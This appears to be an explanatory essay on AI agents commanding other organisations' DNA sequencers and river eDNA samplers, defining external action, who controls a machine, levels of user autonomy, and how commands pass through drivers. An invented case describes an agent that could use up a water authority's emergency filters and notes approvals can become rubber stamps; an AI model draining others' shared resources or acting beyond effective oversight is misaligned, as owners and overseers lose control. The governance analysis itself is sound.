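# AI control of outside sequencing and sample-collection equipment: what counts as external action and who is in control

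## The equipment, the AI agent and the parties involved

AI agents, which are AI models in software that lets them take a series of steps toward a goal, can now operate laboratory and field equipment, including machines that read DNA, robots that move liquids, and samplers that draw water from rivers and the sea. This equipment often belongs to someone other than the company that built the AI or the person who gave it the task. For example, a university may buy time on a commercial laboratory's machine, or borrow a sampler from a public agency, and let an AI agent send the commands. It is then unclear when the AI's output becomes an action in the world, and who controls a machine that several parties can access.

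### What a DNA sequencer does

DNA is a long molecule built from four bases, the chemical units adenine (A), thymine (T), cytosine (C) and guanine (G). NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, defines sequencing as determining the order of these bases. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. A sequencer reads many fragments of a genome rather than reading it from end to end, and other software later matches the fragments to known sequences or pieces them together.

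Much of the work happens before sequencing. Laboratory staff first extract the DNA by breaking open the cells in the sample and washing away everything except the DNA. Extraction machines do the same for dozens of samples at a time. Next comes library preparation, which IDT's *How DNA sequencing with next generation sequencing (NGS) works* describes as adding adapters, short pieces of known DNA, to the DNA fragments. An adapter can carry a barcode, a sequence that marks which sample a fragment came from, so a laboratory can mix many samples in one batch and sort the data afterwards. Staff load the finished mixture, called the library, onto a flow cell, which NYU Gencore's *NGS Sequencing Technology and File Formats* defines as the chip that carries the DNA into the sequencer. A liquid handler, a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between tubes, can take over much of the pipetting.

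Two methods of reading DNA are common. In sequencing by synthesis, the instrument builds a copy of each fragment and detects a fluorescent label on each base as it is added. These reads are 100 to 300 bases long, according to IDT. The other method uses nanopores, which are protein channels a few billionths of a metre wide, set in a membrane with an electrical current running across it. According to Oxford Nanopore, which makes these devices, an enzyme feeds a single strand through the pore at a controlled speed, and the bases inside the pore change the current in a characteristic way. Software then turns the record of the current into letters, a step called basecalling. Oxford Nanopore does this with neural networks trained on DNA of known sequence.

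The letters from one fragment make up a read. The software infers each read from a signal, and it sometimes inserts a base that was not there or misses one. The instrument therefore saves its reads with quality scores, as Thermo Fisher's *Introduction to next-generation sequencing technology* notes. The usual files are FASTQ, a text format for reads and their scores, and BAM, which can also record where each read matches a known genome. A distant customer receives nothing from the sample except such a file.

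A run is one sequencing job from start to finish. Oxford Nanopore's *MinKNOW Technical Document* (2024), the guide to the company's control software, lists the settings an operator chooses beforehand, including the flow cell, the chemistry kit, the run time, the shortest read worth keeping, and the output folder. A script then sets the temperature and voltage and manages the run. On some nanopore machines, the software can also reject a strand partway through reading it. Runs last from under an hour to 72 hours, or until the pores wear out. The operator can watch the data arrive and stop the run early, but stopping does not restore the pore life or chemicals already used.

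### What a sampler does

Animals and plants leave DNA in their surroundings, known as environmental DNA or eDNA. MBARI, an ocean research institute in California, lists shed cells, skin, waste and mucus among its sources. By collecting water and sequencing the DNA in it, researchers can detect a rare fish or an invasive mussel that nobody has seen. Traditionally, a person goes to the river with a pump and a filter. This is expensive in remote places and leaves long gaps between samples, when an animal may pass through. *Field trials of an autonomous eDNA sampler in lotic waters* (2024), a US Geological Survey publication on flowing waters, gives the labour of frequent sampling as one reason to automate it.

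An automatic sampler is simpler than a sequencer. *eDNA Sampler* (Belinga, Prince and colleagues, 2024) describes one from Oregon State University that holds up to 24 filters. A pump draws river water through one filter while valves close off the rest to keep DNA from one sample out of the next. Pumping stops at a set volume, time or pressure. The machine then floods the filter with ethanol to preserve the DNA and records the filtered volume on a memory card. Users program it and schedule samples through a web application over local Wi-Fi. Other samplers take commands from much farther away, and MBARI's newest river model lets a researcher run several units from one web page.

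A sampler of this kind produces preserved filters and a log, but not a sequence. *A state‐of‐the‐art review of aquatic eDNA sampling technologies and instrumentation* (Yamahara, Allan and colleagues, 2025) treats DNA analysis inside the sampler as a capability still in development, so somebody normally has to fetch the filters and take them to a laboratory. Days or weeks can pass between the pump running and anyone learning what was in the water. By then that water has gone downstream, so nobody can take the same sample again.

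### AI agents, tool calls and programmable interfaces

The AI models considered here are mostly large language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. Weber (2026) states in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* that such a model cannot act and can only produce text. It can affect other things through tools, which are operations that other software carries out for it.

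An AI model requests operations through tool calls. A programmer gives the model a list of available operations, with a description of each and of the values it needs. To collect a water sample, for example, the model might output the operation's name, a filter number and a volume of 1,000 millilitres in a fixed format. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from the developer of the Claude models, stresses that the model runs nothing itself. The surrounding software extracts the values, performs the operation and returns the result as text, perhaps that filter 7 took 940 millilitres and the pump stopped at its pressure limit. The model processes this result and produces either another tool call or a final answer. This loop can repeat many times with no person involved.

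Weber points out that the software around the model holds the passwords and the code that runs the tools. The model receives only the tool descriptions and the results. An agent in charge of a river sampler therefore gets information about the river only from those texts and any connected camera or sensor. If the log omits a cracked hose and no camera or sensor detects it, the agent has no information about it.

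There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Weber counts any component that answers a prompt, with or without tools, and reports that other writers require tool use, planning or some control over the sequence of steps. OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. The OECD description is the useful one for laboratory equipment, because a chatbot that only explains how to change a filter does not operate anything. Weber also found that products sold as "copilots" generally have the user confirm each step, while those sold as "agents" plan and carry out several steps and show the user the outcome. Users of the two have very different degrees of control over a sampler, even if it receives identical commands.

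For an AI agent to control a machine, the machine must accept commands from software. A programmable interface is a documented set of commands and replies through which one program can operate another program or a device. A modern sequencer or sampler may have one, but plenty of laboratory equipment has only buttons. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory in Berkeley where the team had to build a fake finger so that the robots could start one machine. Even instruments with interfaces mostly do not communicate with one another. Anthropic wants to solve this problem with its Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for devices that AI agents operate.

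### Who is involved

The developer builds the AI, the deployer puts it into use, and the user gives it a task. The user is often an employee of the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which gives the definitions in the EU's AI Act, makes a similar distinction. A "provider" is a body that develops an AI system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A "deployer" is a body that uses an AI system "under its authority", other than for personal, non-professional purposes. One organisation can be both, for instance by building an agent for its own use. Neither definition mentions the owner of a machine that the AI system operates.

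That owner is often a different organisation. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by researchers at OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, describes experiments that cut the cost of making proteins by 40 percent. OpenAI's language model worked with Ginkgo's automated cloud laboratory, which customers use over the internet. Sampling can divide the roles among more organisations. ECO Magazine's *NatureMetrics and DOT Launch Autonomous Aquatic eDNA Sampling Solution* reports on a sampler from the instrument maker DOT that collects DNA for analysis by a second company, NatureMetrics. A third, the survey firm Fugro, planned to use it on long campaigns at sea. The Oregon sampler is available for seasonal rental. An equipment maker may never meet the people who operate its product, but it wrote the control software and set the product's operating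 limits.

The parties also include the people whose land, water or bodies the samples come from. In 2024, MBARI installed a sampler on the McCloud River in California to look for young salmon. Its partners were a university, a federal fisheries laboratory and the Winnemem Wintu Tribe, whose ancestral lands include the river's watershed. In other projects, local people may have no part in the decision to sample. *Revisiting genetic data stewardship practices in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) argues for building Māori data sovereignty, the authority of Māori over data that concern them, into the handling of genetic data, including eDNA. Many of the species these data come from are treasured and in the care of Māori guardians.

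Wildlife samples can also contain human DNA. *Inadvertent human genomic bycatch and intentional capture raise beneficial applications* reports that deep sequencing of eDNA picks up human genetic information as readily as that of the target species. The researchers also searched for human DNA in the environment and recovered some that was identifiable. A fish survey may therefore record the DNA of someone swimming upstream without their consent. That swimmer would be a third party, which means anyone the work affects who has no agreement with the AI's developer or deployer.

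### An invented example: one river, two machines

The following case is invented. A university wants early warning of an invasive crayfish in a river that also supplies a town with drinking water. It licenses an AI agent from an AI company and gives the agent access to rainfall and river-level readings. The local water authority owns a riverbank sampler with 24 single-use filters and has given the university an account on it. The agent uses that account to choose when the sampler collects a sample. Every four weeks, a technician from the authority replaces the used filters and sends them to a commercial laboratory. Staff there extract the DNA, prepare the library and load the flow cell. The agent then sets the run time on the laboratory's sequencer and starts the run through the laboratory's programmable interface, which also lets it stop the run.

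| Party | Role | What it wants | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Developer | Paying customers and no incidents | The agent's tool calls and their results, if the contract allows; neither machine |
| University | Deployer | Crayfish DNA, above all from the days after heavy rain | The agent's full record and the data files; not the riverbank |
| Ecologist at the university | User | A reliable result for a study | The agent's summaries, and the full record on request |
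| Water authority | Owner of the sampler | Safe drinking water, with filters to spare for a pollution emergency | Time, filter number, volume and account name for each sample; not the reason for it |
| Commercial laboratory | Owner of the sequencer | Full machines and clean runs for all its customers | Sample labels, run settings and reads; not the conditions at the river |
| Manufacturers of the two machines | Equipment makers | Use within the limits they specify | Fault reports, if the owners send them |
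| People who live by the river | Third parties | Clean water, and privacy | A metal box on the bank |

None of the parties in the table has bad intentions, but their interests conflict over the filters. At one sample a day, 24 filters last 24 days, four days short of the technician's next visit. If the agent switches to a sample every six hours after a storm, they last six days. The university then gets the data it most wanted, but the authority has no filters left if a tanker overturns upstream the following week. The authority's staff could see each filter being used, as a log line under the university's account name, but the line would look the same if the ecologist had ordered the sample by hand. The agent receives a count of the remaining filters. It has no information about the authority's wish to keep some back unless a person has put that wish into its instructions or the sampler's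 software.

By late 2026, AI agents had completed long experiments using many connected instruments. AutoDNA, a Chinese laboratory for DNA work, is a recent example. 中村 (2026) points out in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* that people still restock the chemicals and maintain the machines. Such systems have shown only that they can run particular experiments in facilities that people have prepared for them.

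## What makes an action external, and when use becomes control

"External action" has no settled definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science and found that all of them include the idea that an agent affects its environment, but the environments have little in common. A standard textbook definition covers anything that acts on its surroundings through "effectors", such as a robot arm, which can break a tube. Another covers simulated characters who wake up, cook breakfast and go to work inside a computer program, without changing anything outside it.

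For laboratory and field equipment, a workable definition of an external action is an AI output that changes something outside the AI system without a further human decision. The AI system is the model plus the software that runs it, including any notes and temporary files that only the agent uses. The change can be as small as a new line in another organisation's access log or a litre of river water drawn through a filter, and it counts whether or not it matters.

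A further human decision is one that a person makes after the output, knowing what it would bring about and having the authority to refuse. Setting the task does not count because it comes before the output. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) uses a similar distinction for harm. Chatbots often cause harm through people who act on their outputs, for example by deploying malicious code that a model wrote, while an agent can hack a website directly. Even if the code is identical, the chatbot's code causes harm only if a user chooses to run it.

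People can also carry out an AI's output without deciding anything. Suppose a laboratory worker loads whichever tube comes next on an agent's list and has no authority to skip one. The worker moves the tube, but the agent's list determines which one, so the list is an external action.

Approval buttons raise a related difficulty, since a user who approves two hundred requests a day may read none of them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, lists "meaningless rubber stamping" by users among its open problems. It makes sense to count a click as a decision only if the user had the time and information to say no. Otherwise a deployer could have any action classed as advice by adding a button. This rule is harder to apply than counting every click, because the log shows the same click whether or not the user had that time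 and information.

A single output can also have several effects, and the definition applies to each separately. When an agent orders sequencing through a laboratory's website, the booking and the bill may follow automatically. Because the sequencing starts only once somebody at the laboratory accepts the order, the agent has made a booking and requested a run.

### Three boundaries

An AI system's output can cross three boundaries. The software boundary separates the system from everything else. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as systems that convert a model's text into tool calls, environment queries or code execution, and this conversion is how an output crosses the software boundary. The property boundary separates what the deployer owns from what others own. The physical boundary separates data in a computer from matter that moves, heats up or runs out. The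 university's agent from the crayfish example could cross several combinations of these boundaries.

| Output of the university's agent | Software boundary | Property boundary | Physical boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of crayfish research for the ecologist | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| A command that renames a file on the university's server | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |
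| A command that deletes a file on the commercial laboratory's server | Crossed | Crossed | Not crossed |
| A command that switches off the university's own freezer | Crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
| A command that starts the water authority's sampler | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |

The property boundary matters because an action that crosses it affects a party that did not choose the AI and may not know one is involved. The water authority's log, for instance, contains only the university's account name. The physical boundary matters mainly because there is often no copy to restore. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe physical environments as places where changes persist and cannot simply be reset. Whether an action is physical is only a rough guide to how serious it is, since a deleted file with no backup is gone for good, while a pump that runs for one second leaves little trace.

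### When information becomes intervention

In *From Recommender to Actor* (*Minds and Machines*, 2026), Rashid tries to identify when a model's output stops being information and becomes an intervention in the world. The paper is about retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and passes them to a model along with the question. These systems increasingly call tools too, so one system can find a fact, reason about it and act on it. Rashid proposes four criteria for "performative action": causal efficacy, autonomy, irreversibility and moral salience.

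*When the Machine Starts to Act*, Rashid's post about the paper, explains the criteria in plainer terms. Causal efficacy means the system can affect things beyond itself, and autonomy means it chooses its own method instead of carrying out exact orders. An action is irreversible if its effects would be hard to undo. It is morally salient if it affects people or things they rely on, such as their rights or institutions. Rashid says a system that meets all four criteria has "delegated executable authority".

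A sample that the crayfish agent orders after a storm meets all four criteria. The pump runs, the agent chose the hour, nobody can reuse the filter or recover the water, and the authority wanted to save filters for a pollution emergency. If the ecologist instead tells the agent to take a sample at six o'clock with filter 7, and the agent passes this on, the agent has not chosen the means, so its output no longer meets the autonomy criterion. But the same pump still draws the same water through the same filter, so this is also an external action under the broader definition.

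The two tests serve different purposes. Rashid wants to know when people have handed over authority that calls for safeguards, so that test has to include the stakes. A definition that counts every log entry would be useless as a trigger for human review. But the stakes are hard to judge at the moment of the command when the equipment belongs to someone else. Without information about the emergency reserve, neither the agent nor the university can tell how much the next filter matters. Small actions also add up, since one sample looks trivial but 24 empty the machine. It is easier to establish first that an external action took place, and then ask the equipment's owner what was lost as a result.

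Rashid's interest in the subject began with an experiment that stayed inside these boundaries. Rashid gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, nearly full access to a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) and watched it build a spreadsheet and an interactive website. The post describes this as seeing something cross a line. The files stayed in a workspace Rashid had set aside for the agent, so nothing reached another party's property or the physical world. Whether the output crossed the software boundary depends on whether the virtual machine counts as part of the AI system. Evidently, a person can feel that an AI has begun to act before it has affected anyone else.

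### Efficacy and directness of impact

Other researchers measure the effects of AI on a scale instead of looking for a threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use the term efficacy for an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal effect on it. They rate efficacy by combining the agent's level of impact (observation only, constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with the type of environment (simulated, mediated or physical). A simulated environment is a bounded space that the agent's operators can often reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people. In a physical environment, it affects material things without going through people.

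The combined scores run from 0 to 5. Observation alone scores 0 in every environment. Constrained impact scores 1 in a simulated environment, 2 in a mediated one and 3 in a physical one, and each step up in impact adds a point. The crayfish agent has few commands and local effects, so it scores 3 when it operates the sampler directly. If it could only suggest sampling times to a technician, it would score 2. The model would be the same in both cases. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings.

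Running an instrument to observe also has physical effects, since a sampler uses up filters and a sequencer uses up its pores. A bigger problem is that the three environments leave out live digital systems. Deleting a file on the laboratory's server, for example, is not simulated, involves no human intermediary and moves nothing material. A large share of tool calls are like this. The scoring is also crude, because an agent with complete control of a simulated world scores the same 3 as the crayfish agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the scores as rough guidance and say the weightings may need to change.

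They also mention a possible numerical measure from earlier research called empowerment, which runs from 0 to 1. It is an agent's capacity to influence its own future sensory inputs through its actions. They would call an agent's impact constrained below 0.33, intermediate from there to 0.67, and comprehensive above that. The measure suits a robot that moves around a room and sees the results, but it suits the crayfish agent badly. When that agent uses the last filter, the water authority loses its whole reserve, but the agent's own inputs barely change, as a count drops from one to zero.

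Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, offer a concept, directness of impact, that is closer to the definition of external action. They define it as the degree to which a system's actions affect the world "without mediation or intervention by a human". They count it among four characteristics that make a system more agentic, along with underspecification (reaching a goal without instructions on how), goal-directedness and long-term planning. They insist that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from people.

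Directness does not depend on whose property is affected. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, which they call autonomous but not agentic. These robots work for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making, inside the factory. They repeatedly cross the physical boundary but not the property boundary. If an AI's output directs such a robot, each movement is an external action, even though its effects fall on the organisation that chose to run the robot.

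The accounts also differ on what a human intermediary has to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call an environment mediated if the output needs human "interpretation, decision-making, or action" to have a real-world effect. By this definition, the worker who loads tubes from a fixed list would be a mediator. Counting the worker makes some sense, because they might notice a cracked tube. But noticing the crack prevents nothing unless the worker is allowed to set the tube aside. That authority makes the worker a decision-maker and breaks the chain between the AI's output and its effect.

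### A hard case: an AI that chose where to sample

A study of American rivers shows how much depends on that authority. According to PNNL, the US national laboratory that conducted it, the study ran from 2021 to 2023, and AI models guided where people took samples. Malhotra, Forbes and colleagues (2026) write in *Harnessing artificial intelligence to automate environmental predictions* that the study aimed to predict oxygen consumption in rivers across the contiguous United States. The AI was an ensemble of stacked regressors, in which one model combines the predictions of several other statistical models. It had no tools to call or machines to operate.

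Each round began with measurements of oxygen use in river sediment. The researchers trained the models on these measurements, then used the models to predict oxygen use at many more sites. In *Automating the Observation-Model Feedback Loop for River Sediment Respiration*, Malhotra and colleagues explain that they prioritised sites for the next round of fieldwork by how uncertain the predictions were and how distinctive each site was. Collaborators then went to the rivers. According to PNNL's *WHONDRS ICON-FAIR Framework*, a page about the research network involved, the network's collaborators carry out studies with free sampling kits. Laboratory staff analysed the samples, and the researchers used the results to rebuild the models.

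Over 18 rounds, the models' predictive power increased more than fifteenfold. The first round missed rivers with extreme values and put the median rate of oxygen consumption 68 percent lower than the last round did. Some of this gain may come from having more data and from laboratory methods that the team improved along the way. Still, the AI clearly had a large influence on which rivers people sampled. Stegen, Goldman and colleagues report in *Continental-Scale ModEx to Understand Sediment Respiration Using ICON Science* that the priority locations shifted significantly over the monthly updates.

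It is not obvious whether the AI acted or advised. Malhotra and colleagues write that the workflow guided the next sampling "autonomously", while Stegen and colleagues call the models' output "guidance". Both descriptions can be right. *Machine learning model inputs, outputs, and scripts*, the study's data package, includes instructions for running the modelling from end to end automatically. The computation could run without people, but someone still had to choose to go to the riverbed with a kit and collect the sediment.

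The AI was therefore advising, provided the collectors could turn down a site. The arrangement suggests they could, because the team was crowdsourcing samples from collaborators, who could decline to visit a site they found too remote. Landowners also had a say. The data package includes thanks to the US Forest Service, several Washington State agencies and the Yakama Nation, among others, for access to the places where one group of samples came from, and to the Yakama Nation's council and fisheries staff for helping to fit the use of the data to the Nation's values. If the collectors had been employees ordered to visit every site on the list, the list would have been an external action, even with people doing all the work.

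The output can be important even when it is only advice. Repeated advice that people usually follow can determine which rivers have data, and no single collector would see the overall pattern. If the same models were connected to a network of automatic samplers, so that the highest rankings started the pumps at those sites, the same ranking would be an external action because of what people had connected it to.

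### Five questions about control

An external action is a single event. Control is a standing power over a machine, and a party can hold it while doing nothing. It is the power to start the machine, set what it does, change or stop it while it runs, and keep others from doing so. To use a machine, by contrast, is only to get a result from it. Five questions help to show who has control and how much:

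- Who can start the machine?
- Who can set what it does, such as the run time or the volume of water?
- Who can change those settings while it is running?
- Who can stop it?
- Who can keep others from using it?

The questions apply to every party, not only the AI agent, because several parties can hold the same power at once. A laboratory that lets an agent stop a run can normally still stop the run itself. The law has its own tests for control, which may produce different results.

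Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, divide control over a program in a similar way. In their scheme, people decide what functions a multi-step agent has, and the system decides which to run, when and how. At the highest level, the system writes and runs new code, and only the system is in control. This control is over software and may not extend to laboratory equipment. If an agent at this level had a laboratory account that only let it place orders, it could write any code and still be unable to stop a sequencer, unless it broke into one.

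The table applies the five questions to four things that an agent might do with a sequencer belonging to someone else.

| What the agent does | Start | Set | Change during the run | Stop | Exclude others | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a sequence file | No | No | No | No | No | Use of the data, no control |
| Orders a sequencing service | Can only request it | Picks from the laboratory's options | No | Can only ask to cancel | No | Use of the service, no control |
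| Starts a run | Yes | Yes, within the laboratory's limits | No | If the interface allows it | Only by occupying the machine | Partial control |
| Steers a run from live data | Yes | Yes, within the laboratory's limits | Yes | Yes | Only by occupying the machine, unless the laboratory grants a reservation | Extensive control |

An agent that starts a run controls the equipment, while one that only orders a service does not. People at the laboratory can delay, query or refuse an order, but a start command goes straight to a machine. The row for ordering therefore assumes that someone at the laboratory reviews the orders. If the laboratory's website sends each paid order directly to a loaded sequencer, the customer's agent is starting runs, even if the button it uses is labelled as an order.

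An agent that steers a run has more control because it can respond to what the sequencer finds. It might end the run once it has enough crayfish reads, or change which DNA strands the machine rejects. The results then depend on the agent's choices throughout the run, and a mistake in the first hour can affect everything after it. The customer might receive a similar file of reads in all four cases, so the file alone is poor evidence of who controlled the machine.

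#### BaseCamp: decisions about the data

The AI system in *BaseCamp* (Bandara, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes important decisions about sequencing without controlling a sequencer. Its work begins once the machine has produced its reads. Software has to check the quality of the reads, match them to a reference genome and list the places where the sample differs from it (variant calling). Existing programs do these calculations reliably, but people still have to decide which program suits a sample, how strict the quality thresholds should be, and whether an odd result points to contamination or a quirk of the machine.

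BaseCamp gives these decisions to six AI agents, which cover quality control, alignment to the reference, variant calling, interpretation, monitoring and reporting. Established programs analyse the DNA. The agents choose and configure those programs, interpret their output and decide what should happen next, with human approval for consequential steps. In the evaluation Bandara and colleagues report, the agents' settings agreed with expert practice. The monitoring agent also found samples that had passed every separate check but whose combined results were implausible.

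For the sequencer, the answer to all five questions is no. BaseCamp's agents can still take external actions, because they launch programs and produce files outside the AI system. These actions stay within the property boundary if the organisation runs BaseCamp on its own computers. The models run locally so that no sequencing data leaves.

The consequences can still be serious. Bandara and colleagues point out that a filter can remove a genetic variant without leaving any trace for later analysts, and that the filtered results may inform medical decisions. BaseCamp therefore keeps a ledger of what its filters remove, and a bioinformatician who disagrees with one stage can rerun it from the saved data. A sequencing run can't be repeated this way because it uses up part of the flow cell and the prepared DNA. An agent that controls a sequencer can waste materials that an agent in BaseCamp's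 position cannot, although a bad filter may do more harm to a patient than a wasted flow cell.

### Autonomy from the user is a separate scale

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user's involvement. This is different from how much the agent can do, which is what people often mean when they call an agent autonomous. The paper describes five levels of autonomy, each named after the user's role.

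At the lowest level, the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent takes the lead. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off-switch. The essay argues that developers can choose among these levels without changing the model, its tools or its surroundings.

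The essay also separates autonomy from agency, which it treats as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency because it can do very little, but it can still have high autonomy if it runs all day in the background and nobody checks its results.

Control over a device is likewise separate from autonomy. Suppose one agent reads every new sequence file overnight and writes reports that go out unchecked. It is highly autonomous, since its user only observes, but it has no control over any sequencer. Another agent can start, adjust and stop a sequencer but needs the ecologist's approval for every command. This agent is much less autonomous, even though its account gives it far more power over the machine. The laboratory cannot tell from the commands it receives whether the ecologist reviewed each one.

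The two scales affect each other in practice. If the agent needs approval to stop a run and the ecologist is asleep, it cannot stop the run in time, so it has less control than the account's permissions suggest. But the laboratory would be unwise to rely on this, because the university could let the agent act without approval while leaving the permissions on the sequencer unchanged.

A user can have complete control over an agent but no control over a machine it has started. The off-switch in the essay shuts down all of the agent's activity, but it would not stop a sequencer that was already running. The sequencer would continue its script, possibly for up to 72 hours, unless someone with an account on it or physical access to it ended the run.

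The essay proposes autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools in a given environment. A certificate would give the laboratory some idea of how closely the ecologist was likely to be involved, but what the agent could do to the sequencer would still depend on the permissions the laboratory had granted.

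### Is control only use by another name?

One could object that this section puts too much weight on the word "control". Anyone who uses a machine decides something about what it does. A person who starts a washing machine picks the programme and occupies the machine for an hour, but it isn't helpful to discuss who controls it. On this view, the rows in the table differ only by degree, so choosing any one of them as the point where use becomes control is arbitrary. It would be simpler to say that some agents use sequencers more than others do.

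The objection is right that control comes in degrees and that the line between ordering and starting can blur, as with the website that sends orders straight to a machine. But use and control can exist without each other, so control is not just a larger amount of use. The water authority can close the university's account even if it has never taken a sample for itself. A customer who receives a sequence file has had the use of a sequencer but has no power over it.

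Control also covers failures to act. Suppose a run goes wrong in its second hour and continues for another 70, wasting the flow cell. An agent with access to the live data and the stop command could have prevented most of the loss, unlike one that could only place orders. Neither agent sent a command during those 70 hours, so neither took an external action, and a record of use would look the same for both. They differ only because the first had a power it did not exercise. If "use" included such powers, we would have no word for simply getting a result.

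### The crayfish example

In the invented crayfish case, a command to the water authority's sampler is an external action because it crosses all three boundaries and nobody makes a further decision before the pump starts. The agent has limited control over the sampler. It can choose when a sample begins, but nothing in the example lets it change or interrupt the pumping, and the authority can withdraw its access.

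The university's account gives the agent no right to keep others from using the sampler, but the agent could do so until the technician's next visit by using all 24 filters. Permissions alone are therefore an incomplete guide to control. An owner also needs to consider what a party could cause by using its permissions to the full.

The agent has more control over the commercial laboratory's sequencer, where it sets the run time, starts the run and can stop it. It cannot change anything else while the machine is running. Starting the run is also an external action, because the laboratory staff's decision to load the flow cell comes before the agent's command. The agent therefore has partial control, as in the table's row for starting a run. The laboratory can also stop the run, and the university can take the agent off the job, though removing the agent would not by itself end a run in progress.

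The AI company has no account on either machine and would answer no to all five questions. But if it released a new version of the model that favoured more frequent sampling after rain, the filters would run out sooner, even though neither the water authority nor the laboratory had changed any settings.

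## How an AI's command reaches the instrument

In the crayfish example, the agent's request for a water sample passes through several pieces of software, written by different organisations, before any equipment at the river moves. The table shows the path of one request, for 1,000 millilitres of water through filter 7, with simplified commands.

| Step | Who wrote the software | The command at this step |
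|---|---|---|
| Model's request | The AI company trained the model; the university wrote its instructions | Collect sample: filter 7, 1,000 ml |
| Checking software | The university, or a supplier of agent software | The same request, either passed on or returned with an error |
| Driver, which translates general commands for a particular device | The manufacturer, the owner, an outside programmer or an AI agent | Set filter to 7; set volume to 1,000; start |
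| Control program | The sampler's manufacturer | Open valve 7; pump until 1,000 ml or the pressure limit |
| Firmware, the software stored in the device's own electronics | The manufacturer, or the supplier of the pump | Timed electrical pulses |
| Valve and pump | Nobody | Movement |
| Returning measurement | The same parties, in reverse order | 940 ml; stopped at the pressure limit |

### What can go wrong on the way

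A model's request can be wrong and still pass the university's checking software. The software can reject a missing value or a filter number above 24. But if the model outputs 100 millilitres instead of 1,000, the software would accept the request, because the format is the same and the sampler can pump either amount.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes protein experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-5 produced designs as digital files. A program based on Pydantic, a software library for validating data, tested whether each experiment was scientifically sound and whether the robots could carry it out. Such a check catches only the kinds of error that its programmers expected. Designs that passed went to Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston, where Ginkgo's own software, Catalyst, ran the machines.

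Checking is harder when an agent writes a whole program instead of filling in a form, because someone or something has to work out what the program would do. Researchers at the Duke Quantum Center and the National Quantum Laboratory built a control system for this problem, which QLab's *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?* presents as a way to let an AI write its own code without endangering expensive hardware. R&D World reports that AutoLabs, an AI program from PNNL, checks its own instructions for a laboratory robot and can find errors before they reach the machine. A self-check is less useful if it relies on the same mistaken assumption as the instruction.

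The driver can introduce errors of its own. If its programmer worked in millilitres and the control program expects tenths of a millilitre, a request for 1,000 millilitres produces 100. The effect can also be wrong when the driver passes on the right number. For example, two centrifuges spinning at 15,000 revolutions per minute put different forces on a sample if one rotor is wider than the other.

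The maker's control program may then queue the job or refuse it. Some makers never planned for commands from outside programs. For example, *Model Hardware Standard*, an article by the IT firm noze on trials of AI agents in laboratories, describes a robotic arm at Carnegie Mellon University that works from a scheduler, which watches a folder for job files. A driver for an arm like this could report success as soon as it saved the file, even if the scheduler never opened it.

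Equipment owners can rarely read or change the firmware. An update from the manufacturer may change how a device responds to a command that worked the day before. Firmware is the last layer of software before the physical parts, and a valve can stick or a hose can crack even if the command was correct.

The measurement an instrument returns can be ambiguous. Tecan's *Evolution displays the liquid level detection (LLD) error clot detected*, a support page from a maker of liquid handlers, lists three usual causes of the "clot detected" error: a clot blocking the pipette tip, foam hiding the surface of the liquid, or the wrong container entered in the software. The sampler's report of 940 millilitres is also ambiguous, since silty water and a kinked hose can both raise the pressure.

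### Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic developed the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) with HHMI Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre in Virginia, and opened a research preview to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026. MHS standardises the driver, so each agent program and each instrument needs only one connection. Connecting five programs to twenty instruments then takes twenty-five connections, instead of the hundred separate pieces of software it could take without a common format.

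Laboratories had shared formats before MHS. noze points to SiLA 2, a 2018 standard for laboratory instruments, and to OPC UA in industry. As noze reads it, MHS adds a description of each device written for an AI model to use, including the device's physical constraints and safety limits.

The MHS driver uses a small set of basic commands. A "read" command gets a value, such as the current temperature, and a "write" command sets one. Anthropic says any hardware device can act on these commands, and that devices and agents can find each other over a network. A general command may still need converting for a particular machine. Tetsuwan Scientific, a company that tested MHS, lets a researcher specify a spin speed without naming a centrifuge. Its software finds a suitable centrifuge on the network and converts the speed into that machine's settings.

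The driver also produces a reference file for each device that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. Much of this information used to exist only in paper manuals or the operator's memory. Users now enter it in ordinary language, either by writing it themselves or by answering an agent's questions. They might record the weight of a robotic arm, which matters for moving it safely.

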